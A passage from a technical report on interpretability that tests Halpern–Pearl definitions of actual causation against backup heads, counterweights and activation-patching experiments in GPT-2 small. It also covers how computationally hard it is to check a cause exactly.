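| Difference above 2.4 | doesn't happen | doesn't happen | but-for cause |

Although the name movers and their backups are a standard example of preemption, freezing these eight heads doesn't make the name movers a cause of "Mary" beating "John", at least on average. Other witnesses might, since the negative name movers also react to the removal and freezing them as well would lower the score further. The result could also differ on individual prompts with a small margin.

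Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested a larger set, replacing the output of all 26 circuit heads, and found that the logit difference fell by about 4.75 on average. That is more than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the intact model on similar sentences, so "John" would usually have the higher logit. On any prompt where this happens, some set of the 26 heads is a cause under the modified definition. Finding out whether it includes a name mover would require tests on smaller sets.

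### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair isn't really caused by backups switching on. In each of their four models, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict, "true" or "false". They gradually reduced the part of these neurons' activation that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and measured the contributions of later components at each step.

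The contributions changed almost in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay level for a while and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of each component's range. They note that this shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. On GPT-2's IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

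This matters for the definitions because a counterweight that lowers the score in the intact run creates a different causal structure from a backup. Suppose P adds 4 points, a counterweight N subtracts half of whatever P adds, and the rest of the network adds 1:

N = −P/2
total = P + N + 1

The total is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Without P it is 1, because N falls to zero as well, and the model still outputs the right name. But if we remove P and freeze N at −2, the total is −1 and the model no longer outputs the right name. P is therefore a cause under all three definitions, just as it would be if N were a silent backup.

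Yet this network has no backup. P overcomes suppression that P itself produced, just as the boulder both endangers the hiker and makes him duck. Andreas and Günther's objection to that verdict therefore applies here too. If self-repair consists mostly of suppression that weakens when a component is removed, holding that suppression at its actual level will often produce causes of this questionable kind.

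Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight as any component whose contribution rises as the main signal falls. This includes a backup that helps a little at first and more later, so the slope alone doesn't tell us which kind of component we have. We also need the sign of its contribution in the intact run. Of the heads in the table above, 10.2 was already helping slightly in that run, so it is closer to a backup. Heads 11.2 and 10.7 were lowering the score, so they are closer to N.

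### Has anyone found true overdetermination?

Mueller argues that removing one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. He notes that researchers can prune or compress many networks with little loss of performance, which suggests that much of what the networks contain is redundant. If a network stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, removing single components will make those kinds look unimportant.

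In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the first two may always fire together, so removing either has little effect. Questions from other domains could activate one without the other. Mueller also considers the reply that partial causes should still show up in the score because networks are graded. He answers that researchers usually apply a cutoff to decide which components belong in a circuit, and a small effect may not reach it.

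He regards backup heads as a case of preemption, which he thinks is easier to discover than overdetermination. Once we know the primary heads, we can remove them and see which heads take over, as Wang and colleagues did. When two heads are both active from the start, we don't know which one to remove first, and may have to search over sets of heads.

But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 fit his expectation that joint effects will usually be additive. Wang and colleagues likewise doubt that training would preserve perfectly redundant parts, though they think redundancy is more likely on a narrow task than across all of a model's behavior.

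Later work has made overdetermination more plausible. Chen and colleagues looked for logical gates in the IOI circuit and found OR gates, mostly between components in nearby layers. An OR gate permits overdetermination, but finding one doesn't establish that two senders are both active and each sufficient on a given prompt. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The circuits differed in structure but appeared to do the same computation, and the researchers suggest that many connections are individually dispensable because information can take another route. A dispensable connection may be redundant or irrelevant, and distinguishing the two requires removing it together with its possible substitutes.

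*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports sets of heads that have an effect only together. The experimenters knocked out groups of heads until the probability of a chosen target class rose above 0.5. This produced 54 sets, averaging about 85 heads each. In the 50 sets with more than one head, no head was enough by itself, and in 37 of the 54, leaving out any single head kept the probability from passing 0.5. Those 37 look much like causes under the modified definition, although AC3 would also require checking smaller subsets with other heads frozen. But the search procedure largely guarantees this pattern, since it adds heads until the probability passes the threshold and then prunes the unnecessary ones. Many small contributions that add up could produce the same result.

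*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which Mueller also co-authored, says only that overdetermination and preemption seem likely to be common. A direct demonstration would need a single prompt on which two heads are both active, where removing either one with the other frozen barely changes the later component or the output, but removing both changes it substantially.

However, the definitions don't require redundancy this strict for an effect such as "Mary" ranking above "John". Heads whose contributions merely add up can be parts of causes under the modified definition. Identifying those causes requires finding the sets of heads that together change which name ranks higher.

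## Do interchange interventions already carry out the test?

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is a standard experiment on network components that resembles AC2. Researchers replace a component's output with its output on another prompt, run the rest of the network, and see how the answer changes. AC2 also concerns what happens to an effect when we set some variables to chosen values, so patching studies may already test for Halpern–Pearl causes. To find out, we can match each kind of patch with a clause of the definition. This matching is original to this report, as are the verdicts on small networks given without a named source.

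### Swapping values between prompts

An interchange intervention needs a base input b and a source input s. We run the network on s and record the value of a variable X, written X(s). Then we run it on b with X set to X(s). For an effect φ, the experiment checks whether

(M, b) ⊨ [X←X(s)]φ

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) relates setting an activation in this way to Pearl's *do*-operator, another notation for [X←x]. Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions for several sources at once, so we can take one head's value from one prompt and another head's value from a second. Their definition doesn't rule out using the base as a source. If we take head B's value from the base, B keeps that value however much the other heads change, so freezing is a special case of an interchange intervention.

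Geiger and colleagues use these swaps to test whether a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. In their worked example, the input is four shapes of three possible kinds, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

Y_1 = (X_1 = X_2)
Y_2 = (X_3 = X_4)
Z = (Y_1 = Y_2)

They built a small network for this task by hand and aligned four of its neurons with Y_1 and four others with Y_2. In the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If the four neurons aligned with Y_1 play its role, copying their values from the source run into the base run should make the network behave as if neither pair matched, and its answer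 should become "true".

The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them, which makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. When agreement is partial, Geiger and colleagues measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two models give the same output.

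### Matching patches to clauses

The effect φ is that "Mary" scores higher than "John". It happens on the clean prompt c but not on the corrupted prompt r. Head A has the value x on c and x′ on r.

In noising, we run the clean prompt with A set to its corrupted value. If the effect disappears, then

(M, c) ⊨ [A←x′]¬φ

This is the but-for test, or AC2(a) with nothing held fixed. If we also freeze a set of other heads W at their clean values w, the condition becomes

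(M, c) ⊨ [A←x′, W←w]¬φ

This experiment tests AC2(aᵐ) for one witness. If the effect disappears, A = x is a cause under the modified definition, because a single event is automatically minimal. By Halpern's result about parts of causes, it is also a cause under the other two definitions. If the effect persists, the experiment rules out only this choice of W and x′.

Researchers who measure a head's direct effect on the logits freeze everything else. The head's new value can then reach the output only through its own contribution to the sum, so the model stops preferring "Mary" only if that contribution falls by at least the whole logit difference. Freezing everything else is one of many possible witnesses, and it is a bad choice for some heads. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend, and freezing the name movers blocks that route.

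*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends path patching, a more selective technique in which a patched head affects only one chosen later component. It distinguishes two structures that look identical under ordinary patching: one where component A affects component C only through component B, and one where A affects C directly while B also takes input from A and amplifies or dampens the result.

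Path patching isn't quite a freezing test, because the chosen component receives A's corrupted value while all the others receive its clean value. In a causal model with one variable per head, A can't have two values at once. But if we add a variable for each connection between components, path patching becomes an ordinary case of AC2(aᵐ) in which we corrupt A and freeze all of its outgoing connections except one.

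We can also set the other heads to values from additional prompts. This tests AC2(a) under a contingency that didn't occur, which the original and updated definitions allow but the modified one doesn't. Passing this test isn't enough to establish actual causation, because the sufficiency clause must also hold.

### Denoising as a contingency on the prompt

In denoising, we instead run the corrupted prompt, set A to its clean value, and check whether "Mary" again scores higher than the alternative. This seems to have little to do with the actual causes of what happened on the clean prompt, since the network is processing a different prompt.

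We can still express it in Halpern's notation if we make the input something we can intervene on. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), as in the causal model used so far, the input is exogenous, so it belongs to the context. Suppose we add an endogenous variable E for the input embedding, the vectors that the first layer receives. Its value is e on the clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one. We can now stay in the clean context and use W = {E}, w = e′ as the contingency:

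(M, c) ⊨ [A←x′, E←e′]¬φ
(M, c) ⊨ [A←x, E←e′]φ

The first line describes the corrupted run, in which A already has the value x′ and the effect is absent, so it satisfies AC2(a). The second line describes a successful denoising experiment, which is the instance of AC2(b) in which we restore no other variables.

AC2(b) also requires the effect to occur no matter which other components we restore to their clean values, and a denoising experiment doesn't check this. AC2(bᵘ) adds only the case where we don't intervene on E. The effect occurs in that case because every variable we set has its actual value.

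The unchecked instances matter. Recall the primary head P whose backup B needs input from an earlier head H:

B = H ∧ ¬P
Y = P ∨ B

On the clean prompt, H and P are on and B is off. Suppose all three are off on the corrupted prompt. If we denoise H, P stays off, so B turns on and the right name wins. The patch succeeds, but H is like Billy, whose rock never reached the bottle, and isn't a cause under any of the three definitions. To discover this, we'd have to denoise H and also restore B to its clean value of 0, which makes the right name lose again.

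So a successful denoising experiment can pick out a head that could have produced the answer but didn't. A more basic problem is that the effect may still occur in the corrupted run, where AC2(a) requires it to be absent. If the corrupted prompt is about three unrelated people, for example, "Mary" may outscore "John" by chance.

| Experiment | What it tests | If it succeeds for one head |
|---|---|---|
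| Noise A | AC2(a) with nothing held fixed | cause under all three definitions |
| Noise A, freeze other heads | AC2(aᵐ) with one witness | cause under all three definitions |
| Noise A, set other heads from further prompts | AC2(a) with one contingency | sufficiency still to check |
| Denoise A | AC2(a) and one instance of AC2(b) | rest of sufficiency still to check |

### Four experiments on small networks

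The next table shows the results of four experiments on small networks from earlier sections. The first two networks are the two-head "or" and the two-head "and". The third is the primary head P with its backup B, as above. In the fourth, heads A, B and C each add 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the network adds −1.5. Heads with no equation of their own are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. An entry of 1 means the right name wins. In the third network, P takes the place of A.

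| Experiment | A ∨ B | A ∧ B | P with backup B | Three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise A, freeze B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No two columns are the same, so the four experiments together distinguish all four networks. No single row does.

The "or" network and the network with a backup differ only in the last row. Freezing the backup reveals preemption because it stops the backup from reacting. In the "or" network, B is already on before any intervention, so freezing it changes nothing. We have to noise both heads to reveal the redundancy.

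Noising both heads also changes the answer in the second and third networks, but the pair isn't a cause in either, because a single head already passes the test. We can't interpret a successful patch on a set of heads without the results for its subsets.

In the "or" network, denoising gives the same result as the original and updated definitions. Denoising A restores the right name, and restoring B as well can't undo this, so the whole sufficiency clause holds and A is a cause. In the "and" network, denoising A doesn't restore the right name because B is still corrupted, even though A is a but-for cause.

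With three votes, neither noising nor denoising A alone changes which name wins. Noising A gives a total of 0.5, so the right name still wins, and denoising A gives −0.5, so it still loses. Yet A is a cause under the original and updated definitions, and part of a cause under the modified one. We find this only if we change A while B is already off. The total is then 0.5 with A on and −0.5 with A off. Someone who tests heads one at a time in both directions, and records only which name wins, will therefore miss every head in this network.

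### What each direction of patching detects

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as finding activations that are necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as finding activations that are sufficient to restore it. In their hypothetical circuits, components A and B feed a component C. If C needs both inputs, noising finds all three components and denoising finds only C. If either input is enough, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C.

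In another invented example, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising with random English words finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects everything before it, so restoring it is enough to recover "Prize" even though the head and the embeddings are still corrupted.

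Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, because either component is enough for the model to work. This is accurate for noising and denoising, since the first and third columns of the table agree on both. But it obscures the difference between duplicates and backups. Under all three definitions, two duplicates have the same status, whereas a primary head is a cause and its silent backup is not.

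Chen and colleagues tried to recover these structures automatically by patching in both directions. They worked with connections between components, and began with a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads feed a single unit. For inputs x that sum the two heads' outputs, and with ReLU(x) meaning x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the unit computes:

AND: ReLU(x − 1)
OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
ADDER: ReLU(x)

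In the first two versions, each head outputs 1. In the third, they output 1 and 1.5, so the unit's value is 2.5 with both heads, 1 or 1.5 with one, and 0 with neither.

They applied three existing methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients. EdgePruning learns which connections it can drop. With noising, all three methods found both connections of the AND and ADDER gates, but for the OR gate, ACDC and EdgePruning found only one connection and EAP found neither. With denoising, the results for AND and OR were swapped, and all three methods still found both connections of the ADDER gate.

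Contingencies explain ACDC's result on the OR gate. ACDC removes the first connection, A, and leaves it out because the output doesn't change. When it then removes the second connection, the output changes because A is already missing. This in effect tests the second connection under a contingency, AC2(a) with W = {A} and A off. But ACDC only tries the contingencies created by its own earlier removals, so the order of the search determines which of the two equal connections it reports.

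Chen and colleagues then ran the methods on GPT-2 small for three tasks: the IOI task, a task about which year could follow another, and a grammatical agreement task. They found one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They labelled connections found only in the noising circuit AND, those found only in the denoising circuit OR, and those found in both ADDER. To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times per component, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Removing a second AND connection added little to the change, removing a single OR connection changed almost nothing, and removing two ADDER connections caused a much larger change than removing one.

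Noising alone also gave less repeatable circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, compared with the combined approach, noising alone led to about 22 more disagreements when using ACDC, 90 more when using EdgePruning and 5 more when using EAP. This pattern fits the OR-gate explanation, because EAP finds no OR connections under noising and so makes no arbitrary choice.

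In the IOI circuits that ACDC found, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates joined heads with different functions.

These labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections appear only in the first and get the label AND. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that the best match occurs when both circuits have the same number of connections. They chose this rule because it kept their measures of mislabelling acceptably low, but a network need not have as many OR connections as AND connections. They also concede that the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than circuits from noising alone. The combined circuits were more complete, however, in the sense that removing them harmed performance on the task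 more.

The labels don't determine which components are Halpern–Pearl causes either. In the network with P, H and B, both P and H pass the denoising test and fail the noising test, which is the pattern for OR, but only P is a cause. A researcher would have to freeze B to distinguish P from H.

### Interactions hidden in a patching score

So far each experiment has had a yes-or-no result. Most patching studies report how much the logit difference changes, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that this number mixes two quantities. For a head A, let

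noising effect = clean score − clean score with A corrupted
denoising effect = corrupted score with A clean − corrupted score
interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

If we score the right name as 1 and the wrong one as 0, each head in the "or" network has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, and the interaction between heads is −1. In the "and" network, each head has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0, and the interaction is +1. If the heads' contributions are additive, the two effects are equal and the interaction is 0.

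Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues relate the size of the interaction to how much the corruption changes the head's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the head, and how curved the later layers' response is. In a transformer, something always bypasses the head because the residual stream carries earlier information past it.

They measured both effects for every head of GPT-2 small on the same 1,000 IOI prompt pairs that they used to study the backup heads. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.575, but its interaction of −2.281 left a noising effect of 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Heimersheim and Nanda had expected a head with a backup to remain visible under noising, citing a finding that the backup compensates for about 70% of the loss. For head 9.9, the noising effect was 11% of the denoising effect, though that comparison covers all interactions,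 not only backups.

The four backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked between 4 and 12 by denoising but between 15 and 128 by noising. Conversely, noising placed all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising placed only one of them there, at rank 19. These nine heads detect the repeated name and pass that information on, which has little effect when the rest of the network is processing a prompt without a repeated name.

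How much the two rankings disagree depends on the corrupted prompt. On GPT-2 small, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.996 for a grammar task where the two prompts differ by one word. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names on GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

Using very similar prompts doesn't solve the problem. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Artificial test networks aren't a good guide to the problem either, because 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from programs with known structure had practically no interactions.

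For the Halpern–Pearl definitions, an interaction indicates that the contingency matters, because the head's effect changes with the state of the rest of the network. It doesn't identify which heads are responsible or how they are related. The interaction is −1 both for the primary head P with its backup and for a head with its duplicate. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues likewise warn that interactions of the same sign can come from quite different relationships between heads.

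Their experiments on groups of heads also show that corrupting more heads doesn't always do more damage. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while corrupting only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. Corrupting all the heads also did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. Corrupting a set of heads can therefore remove the effect even if corrupting a larger set that contains it does not. So if the model still gives the right answer after a large group is corrupted, that group may still contain a cause.

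### What a single patch leaves out

AC2 requires that some witness exist. Dyrkolbotn describes the theory as quantifying over partial interventions, which leave an arbitrary set of variables undisturbed. A patch fixes one such set in advance. In a typical sweep over a model's heads, that set is always all the other heads, which respond as they normally would.

Minimality needs further patches. Two heads are jointly a cause under the modified definition only if neither is enough alone, whichever others we freeze. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest set of components for a behaviour. They only test that the set they found is sufficient.

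"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning in this literature than in AC2(b). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and describes denoising as the test for this. One run is enough to test this for a given pair of prompts. AC2(b) requires the effect to persist whichever variables are reset to their actual values, and the example with H shows that a head can pass the denoising test but fail this condition.

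Researchers sometimes combine patches into chains. If A affects B and B affects the output, they include A in the explanation. Mueller points out that the output need not depend on A in such a chain. For example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Mueller discusses Halpern's conditions under which dependence does carry over, and thinks them unlikely to hold in most networks, where many components influence B at once and many paths bypass it.

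Links inside a chain can still be worth finding. Mueller reports a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, in which a feature that promotes the next number had no incoming connections, because nothing upstream had changed the final output enough to qualify. He then set out to explain that feature's activation instead of the output. The new circuit ran from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. In the language of the definitions, he changed φ from the output to an intermediate event, and found causes of that event that had not shown up as causes of the output.

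### Does a faithful simpler model keep the same causes?

Causal abstraction tests something different from actual causation, even though it involves far more than one patch. It requires the network and the simpler model to agree across a range of settings and prompts, whereas actual causation requires at least one setting in which the effect depends on the cause.

Even when two models agree perfectly, they can differ in their actual causes. In the story of Suzy and Billy, the small model is BS = ST ∨ BT, and the larger model adds a variable for each rock's hit. Both give the same result for the bottle under every intervention on the throws, so the small model is a faithful simplification of the larger one. But Billy's throw is a cause, or part of one, only in the small model.

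Geiger and colleagues prove that we can build any alignment between a network and a simpler model from three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Each operation can change a verdict, as we saw in the earlier examples with omitted neurons, grouped neurons and graded polluters.

The modified definition offers a limited guarantee. Suppose a variable is a cause in the simpler model, and every value in its witness comes from some input. Because the models agree, the corresponding swap in the network also removes the effect, so the group of neurons aligned with that variable satisfies AC1 and AC2(aᵐ). The group may not be minimal, but it contains a minimal subset that satisfies both conditions, so at least one of its neurons is part of a cause.

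This doesn't work for non-causes. The network may contain further variables, and freezing one of them may reveal a dependence that the simpler model can't express, as in the earlier example where two duplicate heads fed three neurons.

Partial agreement is an even weaker basis. If a network and an algorithm agreed on 99.9% of the 531,441 double swaps in the task with shapes, they would disagree on about 531, and the verdict on a particular prompt may depend on just one of them.

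### A basic operation with one decisive result

There is a good case that interchange interventions carry out the test in effect. Every formula in AC2 describes what happens after we set certain variables to certain values, and we can check any such formula with a patch that has enough sources, as long as the values come from real prompts. The restriction to real prompts is an advantage, because it excludes the huge vectors and finely tuned values that would otherwise make almost every head a cause. Researchers also already go beyond patching one head at a time and run the experiments that the definitions require. Wang and colleagues removed groups of heads and measured direct effects, and Gong and colleagues froze the backups while removing the name movers.

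The case against is that the definitions mostly specify which experiments to run and how to combine their results, and patching specifies neither. It is like testing whether a number is prime by trying one divisor, which settles the question if the division comes out even but otherwise leaves us knowing little more than before. Studies also typically average a score over many prompts, which can hide a prompt on which a head was decisive.

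The second case is stronger overall, with one important exception. If we noise a single head on a single prompt, with or without freezing others at their clean values, and the correct name no longer scores highest, that head is a cause under all three definitions. No search or further check can overturn this within the chosen causal model. Any other result is only one step in a longer test.

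## How hard it is to check a cause exactly

If noising one head leaves the output unchanged, that head could still be a cause. To rule it out, we have to check every set of other heads that we might freeze. Complexity theory describes how quickly this kind of search can grow. Arguments and counts below without a named source are original to this report.

### NP, co-NP and the next level up

A yes-or-no question is in P if some method answers it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that we can check this quickly, even if the proof is hard to find. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of "true" or "false" to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Any such assignment is a proof that the answer is "yes".

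A question is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. For example, the question of whether a formula is false under every assignment is in co-NP, because one assignment that makes the formula true proves the answer is no.

The next level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions with two stages. A question in Σ₂ᴾ asks whether some choice makes a condition hold for every possible response. For example, can we set half of a formula's variables so that the formula is true however someone sets the other half? Writing down our half no longer proves the answer, since there may be exponentially many ways to set the rest. Π₂ᴾ relates to Σ₂ᴾ as co-NP does to NP.

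Each question in D₁ᴾ combines an NP question with a co-NP question, and its answer is "yes" only if both of their answers are "yes". One example is "Does the largest group of mutual friends have exactly k members?", because there must be a group of k and no larger group. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues introduced D₂ᴾ, which combines Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ questions in the same way, to classify how hard it is to check a cause under the updated definition.

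A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and we can quickly translate every other question in the class into it. No known method answers any NP-complete question quickly on all inputs, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### What each clause costs

AC1 is cheap under every definition, since we only have to solve the equations once. The other clauses differ.

| Definition | AC2 | AC3 | Whole check |
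|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | automatic for single events | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Original, binary variables | NP-complete | automatic for single events | NP-complete |
| Updated, with or without binary variables | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | co-NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |
| Modified, single events | NP-complete | automatic | NP-complete |

Halpern proved the results for the modified definition. Checking AC2(aᵐ) for a proposed witness requires solving the equations only once, so the clause is in NP. A set violates AC3 if a strict subset of it has its own witness, and that witness can be checked the same way, so AC3 is in co-NP.

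The original definition is harder to check because of its sufficiency clause. After choosing a contingency, we have to check that the effect still holds no matter which variables we restore, and this requirement raises AC2 to Σ₂ᴾ. AC3 adds no difficulty, because causes under this definition are always single events. The updated definition allows conjunctions, so AC3 requires us to rule out smaller sets, and checking each one is itself a Σ₂ᴾ question. Checking a single-event cause under the updated definition is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

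When each variable has only two values, the complexity of checking a cause under the original definition drops to NP. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues say this is because we can omit the restorations from AC2(b) in binary models. Taken literally, that can't be right, because the rock-throwing model with hits is binary, and without the restorations Billy's throw would count as a cause, with W = {ST} and w = 0.

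A slightly different shortcut does work. Suppose a contingency passes AC2(a) and AC2(b), and compare the run where X has its actual value with the run where we change X. We can extend the contingency in two steps:

1. Some variables in Z have their actual values in the run with X changed. Fix them at those values. That run stays the same, and AC2(b) guarantees that the effect still occurs in the other one.
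2. Every remaining variable in Z now has its non-actual value when we change X. If it has the same value when X is at its actual value, fix it there too, which changes neither run.

The variables still in Z all return to their actual values when X does, so restoring them changes nothing. We can check such a contingency with two runs, so the question is in NP. The voting machine shows why the variables must be binary for this argument. Its total is 2 in the actual case. Under the contingency, the total is 1 with the first vote and 0 without it, so restoring that vote neither returns the total to its actual value nor leaves it unchanged.

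The updated definition gets no such discount. Even in a binary model, AC2(bᵘ) requires the effect to survive every part of the contingency.

### Choosing what to freeze is choosing an assignment

Halpern shows that the modified definition is at least as hard as satisfiability by turning any formula into a causal model. Call the formula ψ, since φ already stands for the effect, and let its variables be X_1 to X_n. The equations are

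X_0 = U
X_i = X_0, for i = 1 to n
Y = X_0 ∧ ψ

In the context U = 0, every variable is 0. We now ask whether X_0 = 0 is a cause of Y = 0.

To check whether X_0 = 0 is a cause, we set X_0 to 1. The variables X_1 to X_n copy it, except for those we freeze at their actual value of 0. Each choice of variables to freeze therefore gives a truth assignment, with the frozen variables false and the others true. Y becomes 1 exactly when that assignment makes ψ true. So X_0 = 0 is a cause if and only if ψ is satisfiable, and a fast way to check causes would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability.

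The proof for AC3 uses a similar model, but every X_i copies U directly, there is one extra variable X_(n+1), and the last equation becomes Y = X_0 ∧ ψ ∧ ¬X_(n+1). The candidate cause is the whole set of X variables, all at 0. If some assignment makes ψ true, setting only X_0 and the variables that are true in that assignment to 1 makes Y = 1. X_(n+1) has to stay at 0, so these variables are a strict subset of the candidate, and AC3 fails. If ψ is unsatisfiable, changing any subset leaves Y = 0, so AC3 holds.

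### The same problem in a ReLU network

These equations look artificial, but an ordinary neural network can compute them. Let ψ consist of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins at most three variables or negated variables by "or". Satisfiability is still NP-complete for such formulas. Keep the equations for X_0 to X_n, and give each clause j one neuron:

V_j = ReLU(4 − 3X_0 − t_j)
logit difference = 0.5 − (V_1 + V_2 + … + V_m)

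Here t_j is the number of true parts in clause j, and a negated X_i adds 1 − X_i to this count, so each V_j is a ReLU of a weighted sum, as in a feedforward layer. We restrict X_0 to the values 0 and 1.

On the actual prompt, X_0 is 0, so every clause neuron is at least 1 and the wrong name wins. If we set X_0 to 1, a clause neuron falls to 0 when its clause is true and stays at 1 when its clause is false. The right name then wins only if all clauses are true. Take the formula (X_1 ∨ X_2) ∧ (¬X_1 ∨ ¬X_2), which is true when exactly one of the two variables is true:

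| Frozen at 0 | X_1, X_2 after X_0←1 | V_1 | V_2 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| X_1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X_2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X_1 and X_2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Freezing X_1 or X_2 alone reveals that X_0 = 0 caused the wrong answer. Freezing neither or both hides it.

The clause neurons are variables too, so we may also freeze them at their actual values. With the simpler neuron ReLU(1 − t_j), V_2 would be 0 on the actual prompt, and freezing it would let us treat its clause as true under every assignment. Using 4 − 3X_0 in place of 1 makes every clause neuron active on the actual prompt, so freezing one only keeps the wrong name ahead.

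Checking whether a head is a cause can be NP-complete even when the heads' contributions simply add up. Suppose all heads are on, each adds a whole number of points, and the effect occurs if the total is at least t. Head A adds 1 point. Under the original and updated definitions, A is a cause exactly when we can switch off some of the other heads so that the total, with A still on, equals t. The same condition determines whether A is part of a cause under the modified definition. Checking this condition means solving subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers from a list add up to a given total.

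### What worst-case hardness leaves open

The subset-sum example is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If we round the heads' contributions to hundredths of a point and they sum to 10 points, there are only about 1,000 possible totals. We can go through the heads one by one, keeping a list of the totals we can reach, which takes about 143,000 simple steps for 143 heads.

These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, as size grows without limit. They imply that no method is fast on every network unless P equals NP. GPT-2 small is a single network of fixed size, and there is no sign that training built a difficult logical formula into its weights. On many prompts the question may be easy, as it is whenever removing one head flips the output. But there is no proof that trained networks are easy cases, and the shortcut for heads whose effects add up doesn't apply to GPT-2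 small because its heads interact.

### How many runs GPT-2 small would need

Suppose we treat each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as one variable across all positions, and allow each head one replacement value besides its actual one. Without any shortcuts, the number of settings to try on a single prompt is:

| Search | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Remove each head alone | 144 |
| Remove each pair of heads | 10,296 |
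| One candidate, every set of other heads to freeze | 2¹⁴³, about 10⁴³ |
| One candidate, every other head free, frozen or replaced | 3¹⁴³, about 10⁶⁸ |

Testing each setting takes one forward pass, which is a complete run of the network. If the network runs a thousand times per second, the first two searches together take about ten seconds, and the third takes more than 10³² years. The fourth search covers only the necessity test of the original and updated definitions, and the sufficiency clause requires more runs.

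The order of the layers makes the third search much smaller for late heads. Changing name mover 9.6 affects only the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11, so freezing any other head at its actual value makes no difference. That leaves 2²⁴ sets, about 16.8 million, which would take under five hours to search. If the three MLPs that come after the head can also be frozen, the search takes about 37 hours. Induction head 5.5 has 72 heads in later layers, so the search would cover 2⁷² sets and take about 150 billion years.

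Under the original definition, earlier heads matter even for 9.6, because a contingency may replace their values. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2013) shows which variables we can ignore. We need only the variables on a path from the candidate to the effect and those that feed directly into the path, and those feeding into it can stay at their actual values unless the contingency changes them. Every head in GPT-2 writes to the residual stream, so we can't ignore any of them. But the 119 other heads in layers 0 to 9 now have two options each instead of three, which reduces the 10⁶⁸ contingencies for 9.6 to about 2 × 10⁴⁷, still far too many to check.

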